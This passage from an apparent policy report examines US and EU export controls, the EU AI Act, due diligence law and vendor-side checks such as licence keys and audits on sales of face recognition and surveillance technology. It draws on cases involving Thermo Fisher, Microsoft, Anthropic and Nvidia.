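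A check could work well for expensive equipment that stays in one place. An inspector can compare the serial number of a DNA analyser or a large server with the export papers and see who is operating it. Small parts, such as the hard drives that police bodies in Xinjiang bought in 2022, are much harder to track, and visiting each one would cost more than it was worth. A single visit also cannot show what the police do with a machine afterwards, and they could move the software to another computer.

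A check that applied only to goods the exporter had declared for Xinjiang would miss goods that went through Shanghai first, which was the planned route for the Thermo Fisher DNA kits for the Urumqi police. To cover resales, the rule would have to require distributors to report later deliveries to the region, and the vendor would have to stop supplying any that refused to report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also need more staff. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requests $106 million and 226 positions, partly to more than double the number of export control officers abroad. BIS received $44 million more for enforcement, according to Miller & Chevalier, and has asked for another $215 million for 2027. The new officers would have to divide their time between police equipment, chips and military technology.

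More money would not get American officers into a police building in Urumqi, because they need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a buyer in China, and it has little reason to let them examine its surveillance of Uyghurs. Compulsory checks would therefore often be refused, but a refusal could still be useful if the law counted it against the buyer. BIS adopted a policy of this kind in 2022, under which it can restrict and eventually list a company if a foreign government keeps preventing a check. A simpler rule for Xinjiang would require a licence before servers and biometric equipment are shipped, and refuse it unless the buyer had agreed to inspections.

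## European Union controls on surveillance exports

Unlike the American rules, the European Union's export controls have covered repression as an end use since September 2021, but only for products that meet a narrow definition of surveillance technology.

Amnesty International drew attention to the gap in the older EU rules in its 2020 report *Out of Control*. It found that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition equipment to the Shanghai police. It also found that the Swedish company Axis had supplied cameras for Chinese surveillance projects, and that the Dutch company Noldus had sold Chinese institutions, including universities in Xinjiang, software that reads emotions from faces. These findings concern sales and do not establish how the buyers used the products.

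### How Article 5 works

The European Union's current law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, requires exporters to get an authorisation before sending anything on its main list, Annex I, out of the EU. The list includes spyware and equipment for intercepting phone calls, but not face recognition. Article 5 is a catch-all control for surveillance products not on the list. The three misuses it covers are internal repression, serious violations of human rights, and serious violations of international humanitarian law, which protects people in armed conflicts.

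Suppose that Alder, the recognition vendor in the invented sale, is based in the EU and wants to sell its library directly to Cedar, an integrator outside the EU that works for a police bureau. If the library counts as a cyber-surveillance item, Article 5 can apply in two ways:

1. The national licensing authority informs Alder that the library is or may be intended for one of the three misuses. Alder then needs a licence.
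2. Alder's own checks make it aware that the library is intended for such a misuse. Alder must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

The authority can act when misuse is only possible, while Alder has to report only intended misuse. But Article 5 does not require the authority to look for risky exports, and officials cannot warn Alder about a sale they do not know about.

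Member states may also adopt a stricter test, under which an exporter needs a licence if it has grounds to suspect misuse. Ten states had done so by May 2026, Belgium only in part, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). The ten include Italy and Sweden but not Germany, France, Spain or the Netherlands.

Once Alder applies for a licence, the authority must consider human rights, the intended end use and the risk that someone will divert the product. It must also take account of a 2008 EU position on arms exports, under which governments must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk of internal repression. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that a duty to consider a buyer's human rights record is too weak to stop such exports.

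An authority that requires a licence normally tells the other member states, which have 30 working days to review the information. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, publishes the requirement only if all of them agree that essentially identical sales should need a licence, so a single government can prevent publication.

### What counts as a cyber-surveillance item

The European Union defines a cyber-surveillance item as a product "specially designed" for watching people covertly. The product must do this with data from "information and telecommunication systems", whether it monitors the data, extracts it, gathers it or analyses it. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the Commission published that October, explain each part of this definition.

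A product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. Products for purely commercial purposes, such as billing, marketing or network security, generally fall outside the definition. However, the guidelines advise makers of network equipment to remain vigilant because of reports of misuse.

Surveillance is "covert" if people cannot objectively expect it. Under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone diverts the data to a purpose that the people filmed do not know about. For example, commuters may know that a metro station has cameras but not that the police compare every face with a list of activists.

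The phrase "information and telecommunication systems" covers most ways of storing, processing or transmitting data electronically. According to the guidelines, a camera that films a public place does not take data from such a system, but a program that analyses stored pictures can.

| Product | How the definition applies | Does Article 5 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that searches stored video of crowds for faces | It analyses data from an information system, but covert surveillance may not be its main purpose | Doubtful |
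| Ordinary networked camera | The guidelines exclude it, even at high resolution | No |
| Recognition library sold to an integrator | It can serve a passport gate as well as a police search | Probably not |
| Complete system of cameras, recognition software and a police database | The guidelines accept that a whole system might qualify | Doubtful, but more likely than for most of its parts |

The crowd search is the hardest case. Under the guidelines, face recognition software for stored video could qualify, but exporters should examine carefully whether it is specially designed for covert surveillance. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in October 2024 that it was hard to see how a system using publicly visible cameras could meet this test.

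The passage about diverted data gives only a partial answer. It makes secrecy depend on what the police tell the public, which can vary between customers, while "specially designed" refers to the developer's intent. A vendor could therefore argue that it built an ordinary investigative tool and that one customer chose to use it secretly. A brochure advertising the tool as a way to follow people without their knowledge would undermine this argument.

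Alder has a stronger case for its library, because the guidelines describe identification and authentication as uses of face recognition "other than cyber-surveillance". But police who search a database for a protester's face are also identifying someone, so this wording helps vendors whose software does what the critics fear. Software like Megvii's "Uyghur alert" would be harder to defend as a general-purpose product, though its seller could still point out that the cameras were in plain view.

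The guidelines mention video surveillance systems as an example of technology that Article 5 does not cover, but Human Rights Watch lists them among the guidelines' examples of technology that the article might cover.

The 2021 reform would not clearly have required a licence for any of the sales that Amnesty described. The Axis cameras would have fallen outside Article 5. Noldus could have argued that it developed its software for behavioural research, and Morpho's face recognition equipment would have raised the same doubts as the crowd search.

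### Parts and whole systems

The guidelines also ask exporters to assess whether a product could become part of a system used for repression. SIPRI's analysts saw this as significant and gave the example of deep packet inspection, a technique for examining the contents of internet traffic. Network operators use it for security, but it can also be a component of a surveillance system. The analysts concluded that Article 5 could apply to such a component even if the maker sold it as a civilian product, provided that the maker had specially designed it for covert surveillance.

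Few general-purpose components will meet that condition. Alder's duty to consider the finished system determines what it should investigate, but does not make its library a cyber-surveillance item. A European integrator that exported a complete police system under one contract might have to notify the authorities. If Cedar bought the same cameras, library and servers from five European vendors and assembled them abroad, perhaps none of those vendors would have to notify the authorities.

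SIPRI also reported that exporters had made limited use of Article 5 and seemed unclear about how to apply it. Businesses had asked for practical examples and case studies during the consultation on the draft guidelines, but the final version contains no case studies. A worked example of a recognition library would have been more useful to exporters than another definition of "covert".

### What the exporter has to know

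Under the guidelines, an exporter is "aware" of misuse only if it has positive knowledge of it. A theoretical risk is not enough. The American threshold is lower and requires only awareness of a high probability of misuse.

CDT Europe, a digital rights group, criticised this approach when the guidelines were still a draft. It argued that an exporter to China, for example, could treat the risk as merely theoretical if Chinese officials claimed a legitimate purpose, even though their government is known to carry out mass surveillance and target human rights defenders. The group wanted the guidelines to link awareness more directly to the situation in the buyer's country. The final text tells exporters to study that situation but keeps the sentence about theoretical risk.

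However, an exporter cannot simply avoid finding out, because under the guidelines awareness requires it to take steps to obtain adequate knowledge. Germany's export authority goes further, warning in a leaflet quoted by Human Rights Watch that wilfully looking away "may be tantamount to awareness". But the exporter has to discover the problem and report its own sale, which is against its commercial interest.

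The warning signs in the guidelines include marketing that refers to covert surveillance, evidence that someone has misused a similar product, and an end user's obvious relationship with a government that has a record of repression. Almost any police bureau in such a country would have such a relationship, so Alder would have to investigate further if it knew that Cedar was working for one.

Exporters should also review distributors and resellers "to the extent possible", using statements about the intended end use. The warning signs in this part of the guidelines all concern the end user, not conduct by the distributor, such as refusing to name its customers. They will not help Alder much if it sells through a distributor that keeps the police bureau's name secret.

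### Resales, brokers and repairs

A vendor can sell to a distributor in another EU country without exporting anything. The distributor becomes the exporter when it contracts with a buyer outside the EU and sends the product there. If Alder is Italian and its distributor is French, the distributor does not have to meet the stricter test that Italy applies to its exporters.

The control is weaker still after the product has left the EU. If Alder sells to Birch, a distributor in Singapore, and Birch sells to a police contractor in Nepal, only the first sale counts as an export under the Regulation. American rules can also cover later sales abroad. If the library met the definition, Alder would still have to notify its authority if it knew, when it sold to Birch, that the police in Nepal intended to use the library for repression.

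The European Union also regulates brokers, who arrange sales between other countries, and companies that provide technical assistance, such as repairs. But the relevant parts of the Regulation refer to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, and do not mention repression. A European engineer could therefore repair a repressive police system abroad without triggering these controls, although new software sent from the EU would count as an export. National law can go further; Estonia, for instance, can require a licence for brokering on human rights grounds.

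### Licences and refusals

In 2024, member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the latest official figures (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Licences | 330 | 293 |
| Refusals | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

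Companies may not apply for licences they expect to be refused, so a low refusal rate does not by itself show that the authorities are lenient. The fall from 20 refusals to 13 is also too small to indicate a trend.

Of the 320 applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for spyware and related tools. If each application was counted only once, 23 remain for everything else, including any unlisted products under Article 5. This is consistent with SIPRI's view that exporters rarely use the catch-all control. The Commission and the member states decide case by case, in an expert group, whether an unlisted product meets the definition.

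The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported no export applications for forensic or investigative tools. Yet the Swedish company MSAB exports tools that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools might not fall under the controls because their makers had not specially designed them for covert surveillance. Trade data show that MSAB sold them to India every year from 2023, but Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone there had used them against critics. MSAB did not reply to the group.

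The Commission's figures list products and destinations separately, so readers cannot tell which technology went where. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission. Seven supplied some, while France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain were among those that refused or did not answer. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that more detail might identify the exporting companies because there were so few of them. This is a reasonable concern for a country with one exporter, but a weaker reason to withhold combined figures for the whole EU.

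The national data show that Bulgaria licensed exports of spyware, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, and that Poland licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. The governments of Azerbaijan and Rwanda both have a record of spying on critics. Bulgaria's economy ministry replied that it had "zero tolerance for abuses" but would not discuss the exports. Poland's economy ministry said its review had found no risk of misuse. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) describes licences between 2018 and 2023 for exports to other likely abusers.

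The data do not name the companies or products, and a licence does not prove delivery. But these cases point to a problem that a wider definition would not solve, because the products were already on the control list and officials approved the applications to export them. CDT Europe gave a similar example from Greece, which admitted licensing exports of the spyware Predator to Madagascar and Sudan. The Greek government said it had issued two licences to the seller, Intellexa, in November 2021, two months after the new Regulation took effect.

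### Banned at home, legal to export

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned several practices since February 2025. Within the EU, companies may not sell or use systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. The Act also bans systems that infer a person's race or political opinions from biometric data, with an exception for some police work. Police may use live face identification in public places only in limited cases, such as a search for a kidnapping victim.

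The AI Act's bans cover putting a prohibited system on the EU market, putting it into service in the EU, or using it there. A French company that sells such a system only to a police force in Asia does none of these things. It would need a licence only if export law required one, and a ban under the AI Act does not make a product a cyber-surveillance item. The bans might still apply if the company runs the system for the foreign police on servers in France, because that could count as using it in the EU.

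In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the AI Act's bans to companies in the EU that sell the forbidden systems abroad, but the final law left this out. The main argument for including exports is that people outside the EU have the same rights, and often less protection from their own courts. During the debate on the Act, CDT Europe made a related argument for export controls: if untargeted face recognition by police is too dangerous in countries with legal safeguards, it is far more dangerous where the state already targets protesters.

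Opponents of an export ban can argue that foreign police would buy from suppliers outside the EU, and that the AI Act regulates the European market, not foreign policing. The objection about the AI Act is mainly about which law should contain the ban. EU law already forbids exports of some goods that have no acceptable use, such as electric chairs.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI Act bans the sale of some systems but only certain uses of others. It prohibits selling certain systems that sort people by race, so a matching export ban would apply the same judgement abroad. But it restricts only the police use of live face identification, and companies may still sell the equipment in the EU for permitted uses, so banning all exports of it would be stricter than the rule at home. A licence that depended on the buyer and the end use would match that rule more closely. Neither an export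 ban nor such a licence would do much about a general-purpose recognition library.

### The review of 2026

The Commission has begun an overall evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation and must report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council (Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*). The evaluation covers controls on surveillance technology, among other subjects, Commission trade official Denis Redonnet told reporters (Yang, 2026, *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review of export control*). The public consultation ran until mid-October (PwC, 2026, *EU Commission*).

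So far, the Commission has updated the control list without changing Article 5. The latest update that the European Commission (2026) mentioned in July 2026 dates from November 2025. One revision covered AI processors, quantum-safe cryptography and advanced materials, according to MLex's *EU's dual-use goods export-control list updated to include new technologies*. The Commission can amend the list itself, but changing the definition of a cyber-surveillance item would require new legislation.

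The most useful change for face recognition would be to remove the word "covert", or to add a separate category for software that searches crowds. CDT Europe objected to the draft guidelines because people also stay away from protests when they can see the cameras. Lawmakers would then have to exempt products such as passport gates, as the abandoned American proposal on facial recognition tried to do. Human Rights Watch wants exporters to publish their risk assessments, and wants the guidelines to fit better with the EU's law on company due diligence.

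Member states can act before the review because the Regulation lets them control unlisted products on human rights grounds. Germany already requires licences for the monitoring centres that police use to intercept communications and for systems that store call records. A government could add crowd-searching software to its national list in the same way, and other member states could then require licences based on that list.

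## Vendor checks before and after a sale

European law would probably let Alder, the recognition vendor in the invented sale, export its library without a licence, and American law would require one only for certain buyers. Alder can still set its own conditions. Software companies already use licence keys and audits to make sure customers pay, and a vendor can use the same methods to find out which police force runs its product.

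In September 2020, the US State Department published detailed advice on vendor checks. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), the advice covers any product that can monitor people or collect sensitive data about them, even if the maker never intended that use. It applies when the buyer is a foreign government or a private body close to one.

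### Before the sale

The vendor first has to work out what its product makes possible. The guidance suggests asking whether the product can collect or analyse sensitive data about identifiable people without modification, and whether other suppliers offer the same thing. It also suggests asking whether the product is a critical component of a larger system that does this, a question that applies to makers of chips and algorithms. Alder's library can collect such data without modification, though many rivals offer something similar. A program that guesses ethnicity would be a custom capability.

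Alder can also remove functions before a sale. Suppose a passport gate needs at most ten face comparisons a minute, and Alder builds that limit into the version it sells for gates. A police officer who wanted to compare one face with 12 million others would need more than two years. With a hundred copies running at once, each search would still take about eight days.

The next step is to screen the reseller, and public records are often enough for a first look. Alder could check who owns Birch and search procurement notices for its earlier contracts. Such a search on Ryan Technologies would have shown that most of its customers were police agencies. The State Department also wants vendors to make resellers carry out their own human rights checks. Its red flags include signs that the stated end user is probably not the only one.

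Vendors may know the end user's name more often than their public statements suggest. Many software companies run deal registration schemes, in which a reseller tells the vendor which customer it is pursuing in return for protection from rival resellers or a discount. If Birch registers the police bureau, Alder's sales staff know who the end user is, even if nobody responsible for human rights checks the registration.

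Birch has a good commercial reason not to tell Alder the bureau's name, because Alder could then sell to the bureau directly. An independent firm could hold customers' names and tell Alder only whether a sale meets its criteria.

Once Alder has the agency's name, it can look into the agency. The guidance recommends checking whether the agency has targeted journalists or minorities, whether the law limits its access to data, and whether courts supervise it. By 2018, an hour's reading would have been enough to answer these questions about the Xinjiang police. The evidence on a city police force elsewhere will often be mixed, so two careful vendors could reach different decisions.

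### Limits that follow the product

Alder has a contract with Birch but none with Cedar, the integrator, or with the police bureau. It therefore has to require Birch to put the same limits into its contract with Cedar, and to make Cedar pass them on to the bureau. Where the seller may not know the final use, the guidance also recommends a licence agreement that binds the end user.

A promise to "respect human rights" is hard to enforce, because the bureau will say it is complying. An auditor can check compliance with a clause that allows searches only for missing people and forbids loading photographs from public assemblies. The guidance also advises sellers to reserve the right to end access or refuse updates based solely on their own judgment that there is evidence of misuse. Otherwise, Alder might first have to prove its case in a court in the police bureau's country.

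A licence key can tie the product to a named site. When Cedar installs the library, the program generates a code from the server's hardware, and Cedar sends this code to Alder with the name of the site. Alder sends back a digitally signed file containing the code, the number of cameras and an expiry date. The library checks the file whenever it starts and won't run on another server or after the expiry date. This works without an internet connection. It also lets Alder ask for the end user's name before activating licences that Birch has bought for stock.

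The key's expiry date matters at least as much as the site. If Alder learns of an abuse at a random moment, the police can keep using a one-year key for another six months on average, compared with about six weeks for a three-month key. But a late renewal could interrupt the search for a missing child, so customers with lawful uses will resist short keys.

Keys work better against a careless reseller than against a determined state, whose engineers may be able to remove the check or copy a virtual server along with its identity. Keys also don't prevent a change of use at the declared site. In the invented sale, the bureau loaded the protesters' photographs onto the same servers that Cedar had declared.

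### Audits, updates and cutting off service

Random audits are a poor way to find a few bad sales. Suppose Alder's resellers make 400 sales a year, and eight of them secretly go to police forces that Alder has refused to supply. If Alder audits 20 sales at random, it has only about a one in three chance of picking even one of the eight. It would do better to focus its audits on projects with many cameras and on resellers that were slow to name their customers.

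An on-site audit can also examine how the police use the system. The police may refuse because their investigations are secret, and sometimes that objection will be reasonable. A compromise would be a log that records how many faces each watchlist holds and how often officers search it, but no names. Auditors could then see, for example, that the police had created a list of 3,000 people the day after a protest.

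Withholding updates works slowly as a sanction because the old version keeps running. It has more effect if the customer needs repairs or wants to connect new cameras. The guidance advises vendors to limit, in particular, updates that add surveillance functions. It also recommends a new review before each renewal and after political changes that make misuse more likely.

The guidance suggests that a vendor facing a credible and serious complaint disable the product remotely or limit upgrades and support while it investigates. Accusations can be wrong, as Human Rights Watch's correction about Megvii's code showed, and a sudden cut-off can harm people who need the police. Alder could first block new watchlists and leave existing searches for missing people running.

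These steps depend heavily on what the vendor sells:

| Step | Chips | Installed software | Hosted service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess what the product enables | Only in general terms | Yes | Yes | Yes, before release |
| Screen the reseller | For large orders | Yes | Yes, if an integrator opens the account | No, since anyone can download it |
| Require the end user's name | For large orders | Yes | Yes | No |
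| Pass on contract limits | Weak after several resales | Yes | Yes | Only as licence terms |
| Tie activation to a site | Rarely; some data centre chips can report their location | Yes, with a key | Yes, through the account | No |
| Audit | Location more easily than use | If the contract allows it | Yes, from usage records | No |
| Withhold updates | Limited effect | Yes, but the old version still runs | Yes | Only future versions |
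| Cut off service | Usually impossible | Only with an expiring key or remote control | Yes | No |

The State Department recommends hosted access over permanent installation for this reason. With hosted access, however, a foreign company may hold sensitive police data, and many governments will refuse such an arrangement. Alder would then have to choose between losing the sale and installing a copy that it can control only through a key.

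### The State Department guidance and the OECD Guidelines

The State Department's guidance imposes no legal requirements, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department develops guidance on export of surveillance technology* points out. But BIS (2023) refers licence applicants to it for help judging whether a buyer raises human rights concerns, and tells them to attach the relevant information to their applications. Ropes & Gray considered it most helpful for sales that need no licence, which include most sales of face recognition.

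Another standard is the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD (2023) describes them as recommendations from governments to companies. The participating governments run contact points that hear complaints and offer mediation but cannot order a company to pay damages.

The 2023 revision made it much harder to argue that responsibility ends with the first customer. The 2011 edition already covered state bodies "directly linked" to a company's products, according to ECOFACT's *Updated OECD MNE Guidelines redefine business relationships*. The new definition of a business relationship expressly includes those who "receive, license, buy or use" the products. A police bureau that runs Alder's library would therefore count as one of Alder's business relationships, even if it bought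 the system from Cedar.

The revised Guidelines also cover foreseeable misuse, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*. The International Bar Association's *Updated OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* says they generally do not cover relationships with individual consumers, so a maker of gaming cards does not have to investigate each person who buys one. The Slovak Ministry of Economy says the revision added expectations on the sale, licensing and use of technology.

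In February 2026 the OECD added guidance on AI. Its recommendations address everyone from data suppliers and infrastructure providers to end users, according to *Responsible AI guidance compass for businesses*. The law firm Freshfields says one group is companies that develop or deploy AI systems, and another is companies that build AI into their own products and services. An integrator such as Cedar could belong to either group.

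OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* criticises the OECD guidance for not singling out governments as users of AI that might misuse it in repressive regimes. This omission is serious for a vendor with police customers, because advice written for banks and hospitals does not explain how to question a buyer that can classify its answers.

### The EU directive and its limits

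The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the due diligence directive, will make some checks compulsory. Lawmakers narrowed it in February 2026, and member states must apply most of it from 26 July 2029.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with that turnover within the EU. Few specialist face recognition developers are that big. National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026) traces these thresholds to a package of simplifications that the European Commission proposed in 2025.

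The larger gap is that companies don't have to look for abuses in how customers use their products. They have to look for abuses in their "chain of activities", which on the supply side includes the design and manufacture of parts. On the sales side it includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product, and only when a business partner does this for the company or on its behalf. If Alder were large enough, it might have to find out whether a distributor mistreated warehouse workers, but not whether the police used the library to track protesters. Birch's distribution might not be covered at all if it bought the licences on its own account.

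A hosted service could be different, because the directive also covers harm that arises from a company's own operations. Its list of abuses includes arbitrary interference with privacy. If Alder ran the bureau's face searches on its own servers, a victim could argue that Alder's operations were part of the interference. An integrator that connected a minority's records to the cameras might face the same argument. It is uncertain whether the argument would succeed in either case.

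The directive treats export-controlled products more leniently still. Once the authorities authorise the export of such a product, its distribution, transport and storage no longer count as part of the chain of activities. This presumably avoids checking one sale twice, but a licensing officer examines the sale beforehand, while due diligence is supposed to continue afterwards. A large spyware maker could therefore lose its duty to monitor its distributors as soon as it received a licence, while the maker of an ordinary camera kept that duty. The licence that Bulgaria granted for exports to Azerbaijan suggests that official approval is a poor substitute for later checks.

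Where the directive does apply, it contains tools that would suit surveillance sales well:

- A business partner cannot use trade secrecy to hide the names of other partners if the company needs them for its checks. But nobody has to disclose classified information or anything that would endanger a state's essential security interests.
- A company has to seek assurances from its direct partners, which pass them on to their own partners. It must also verify compliance.
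- As a last resort, it must stop making new deals with the partner and suspend the activities concerned if the contract's governing law allows. It need not suspend them if doing so would cause manifestly more severe harm.

The 2024 version also required companies to end some relationships, but the amended text requires at most suspension. It also gives small resellers more protection from questions, since a company may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get it elsewhere. That will often be true of the name of a reseller's police customer.

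Fines cannot exceed 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is €45 million for a company with a turnover of €1.5 billion. Whether victims can sue depends mainly on national law.

During negotiations over the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), campaigners asked for rules on how customers use technology. Companies had too little incentive to follow the voluntary standards they had accepted, according to the open letter in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*. A counterargument is that a vague duty would produce paperwork instead of protection, but this is less of a worry when a software vendor already issues a key for each site.

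The Commission must report by July 2031 on whether the definition of the chain needs to change and whether the law should cover smaller companies in high-risk sectors. Member states may not have to wait, because the European Union lets them adopt more specific rules for particular products or services. A government could try to use this to require checks on sales of police surveillance software.

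### Thermo Fisher and the DNA kits

Thermo Fisher makes DNA equipment, not AI, but its experience helps show what a vendor can achieve by ending its own sales. In December 2017, Human Rights Watch identified the company as a supplier to the Xinjiang police. Fourteen months later, Thermo Fisher promised to stop selling equipment in the region. IBM similarly banned sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet.

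In June 2021 The New York Times reported that Chinese companies were still buying the equipment and reselling it to the Xinjiang police. Thermo Fisher replied that its authorised distributors had agreed to follow its multi-level purchasing process to prevent such sales. It also said the distributors and users in the newspaper's documents were not in its system.

If that was true, the company screened the resellers it knew about while the goods went through others. An authorised distributor can sell to a wholesaler, which can sell to a firm in Urumqi, and each may record an innocent-looking customer. But this explanation does not fit the Urumqi police contract of September 2020 very well, because those kits were to come from Thermo Fisher's own subsidiary.

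Thermo Fisher also had more leverage than most software vendors because police laboratories use up DNA kits and have to reorder them, much as a software customer has to renew an expiring licence key. The company could have recorded which batch went to which distributor and stopped supplying any distributor whose batches appeared in Xinjiang.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The provider of a hosted service can disable it after a sale, as Microsoft did in September 2025 for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In August The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic spying agency, stored huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Some of the data was in the Netherlands.

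Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged, however, that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August article, it ordered a second review, which relied on Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents, messages and other records because its privacy commitments protected the customer's files. The review found support for parts of the article, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled the services concerned, and its president, Brad Smith, said that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

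Microsoft sold directly to its customer, so the end user was easy to identify. Before the journalists published anything, Microsoft already had the records it later used in September. It had not acted on them, perhaps partly because its first review covered only harm to people in Gaza and not mass surveillance.

The cut-off had limited effects. It applied to particular services, and Microsoft continued other work for Israel, including on cybersecurity. According to The Guardian, the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. A vendor that hosts its service can stop its own participation quickly, but a customer with some warning can take its data to a competitor.

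### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most vendors in these cases said that they could not control their customers. In early 2026, by contrast, the US Defense Department objected to Anthropic's control over how it used the Claude models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies with Amazon Web Services and the integrator Palantir, which builds data platforms for governments. It signed its own agreement with the Department of Defense in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. That September the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement because its terms barred some kinds of surveillance. Its limits therefore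 applied to integrators as well as agencies.

It is less clear how much Anthropic could learn about the use of its model when an integrator supplied it. Press reports said the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about this. Anthropic said it had not discussed specific operations with the department, or with partners except in routine technical discussions. If the official was right, Anthropic had to ask Palantir what the military had done, and the question caused offence.

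Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Limiting use to what is "lawful" would therefore allow much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. The company said its two exceptions had not delayed any government work so far.

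The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal. It argued that elected governments and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a private supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. This is a serious argument in a democracy with working courts. But a repressive government that writes its own surveillance laws could use the same argument, so a vendor that accepted it everywhere would have no limits on use by the governments most likely to abuse its products.

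On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Military contractors, including integrators, then had to consider whether they could keep using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, and that its models would run only in the cloud, where its safeguards applied. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

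The dispute shows that a vendor can refuse a powerful customer before any abuse comes to light, though refusing may be costly. A smaller vendor might not survive the loss of its main government buyer.

### Nvidia's programme of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced stricter checks on where its chips go. It will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips.

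The company will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, and it is applying the new American remote-access rules worldwide. It has created a national security intelligence team and the post of chief compliance officer, who reports to the chief executive and the board.

C4ADS traced restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutes, and recommended that chip makers verify that their products reach only authorised buyers. A location check could show that a server sold to a neocloud in Malaysia is now in China.

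But the tool shows only where chips are, which is just one of the things that matter for repression. If a police contractor rents chips in a data centre that has permission to hold them, the location will look correct. The requirement for neoclouds also does not cover the gaming cards that the school in Yanqi ordered, or the small processors that a camera maker buys from a distributor. BIS's January rule in the Federal Register requires screening of remote users for chip sales to China, but even that screening could let through a police force that is on no restricted list.

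Nvidia faced outside pressure before the announcement. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had asked the company to answer questions by 18 June about the illegal diversion of products worth billions of dollars. The letter said it was unclear whether public reports or indictments had led Nvidia to revise its customer checks. In *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, Morales described reports that Nvidia had cut its list of approved buyers and sent inspectors to check whether customers were genuine. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the November programme came as Huang, the chief executive, prepared to face questions in Congress that week.

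### Cost, secrecy and publicity

Checking sales is a modest expense for a specialist vendor. If Alder spent three hours on each of its 400 sales, the work would take 1,200 hours, less than one employee's working year. Losing a large police contract would cost far more. A chip maker with millions of sales through wholesalers cannot check each one, but it can ask about server orders and about customers who request engineering help.

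The vendor's incentives are often a bigger obstacle. Sales staff earn commission when a deal closes, while the compliance officer who stops it brings in no revenue. Alder could pay the commission only after Birch has named the end user, so that its sales staff would also want to know who it is. It could also let a committee outside the sales department decide whether to sell to police.

Police can legitimately keep some information from vendors. A force investigating a kidnapping should not have to tell a foreign software company whom it is looking for. But a vendor can ask which agency runs the system and what kinds of watchlist it keeps without asking for the names on them. If the buyer refuses to disclose even this, the vendor cannot tell whether it is a lawful customer or a repressive one.

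Thermo Fisher, Microsoft and Nvidia all tightened their limits after outsiders exposed a problem. Companies can also act without publicity. Anthropic set its limits before its dispute became public, and other cases may be hidden because a vendor that turns down a police contract usually leaves no public trace. But Microsoft's first review and Thermo Fisher's distributor checks both missed sales or uses that journalists found, so internal checks alone deserve limited trust.

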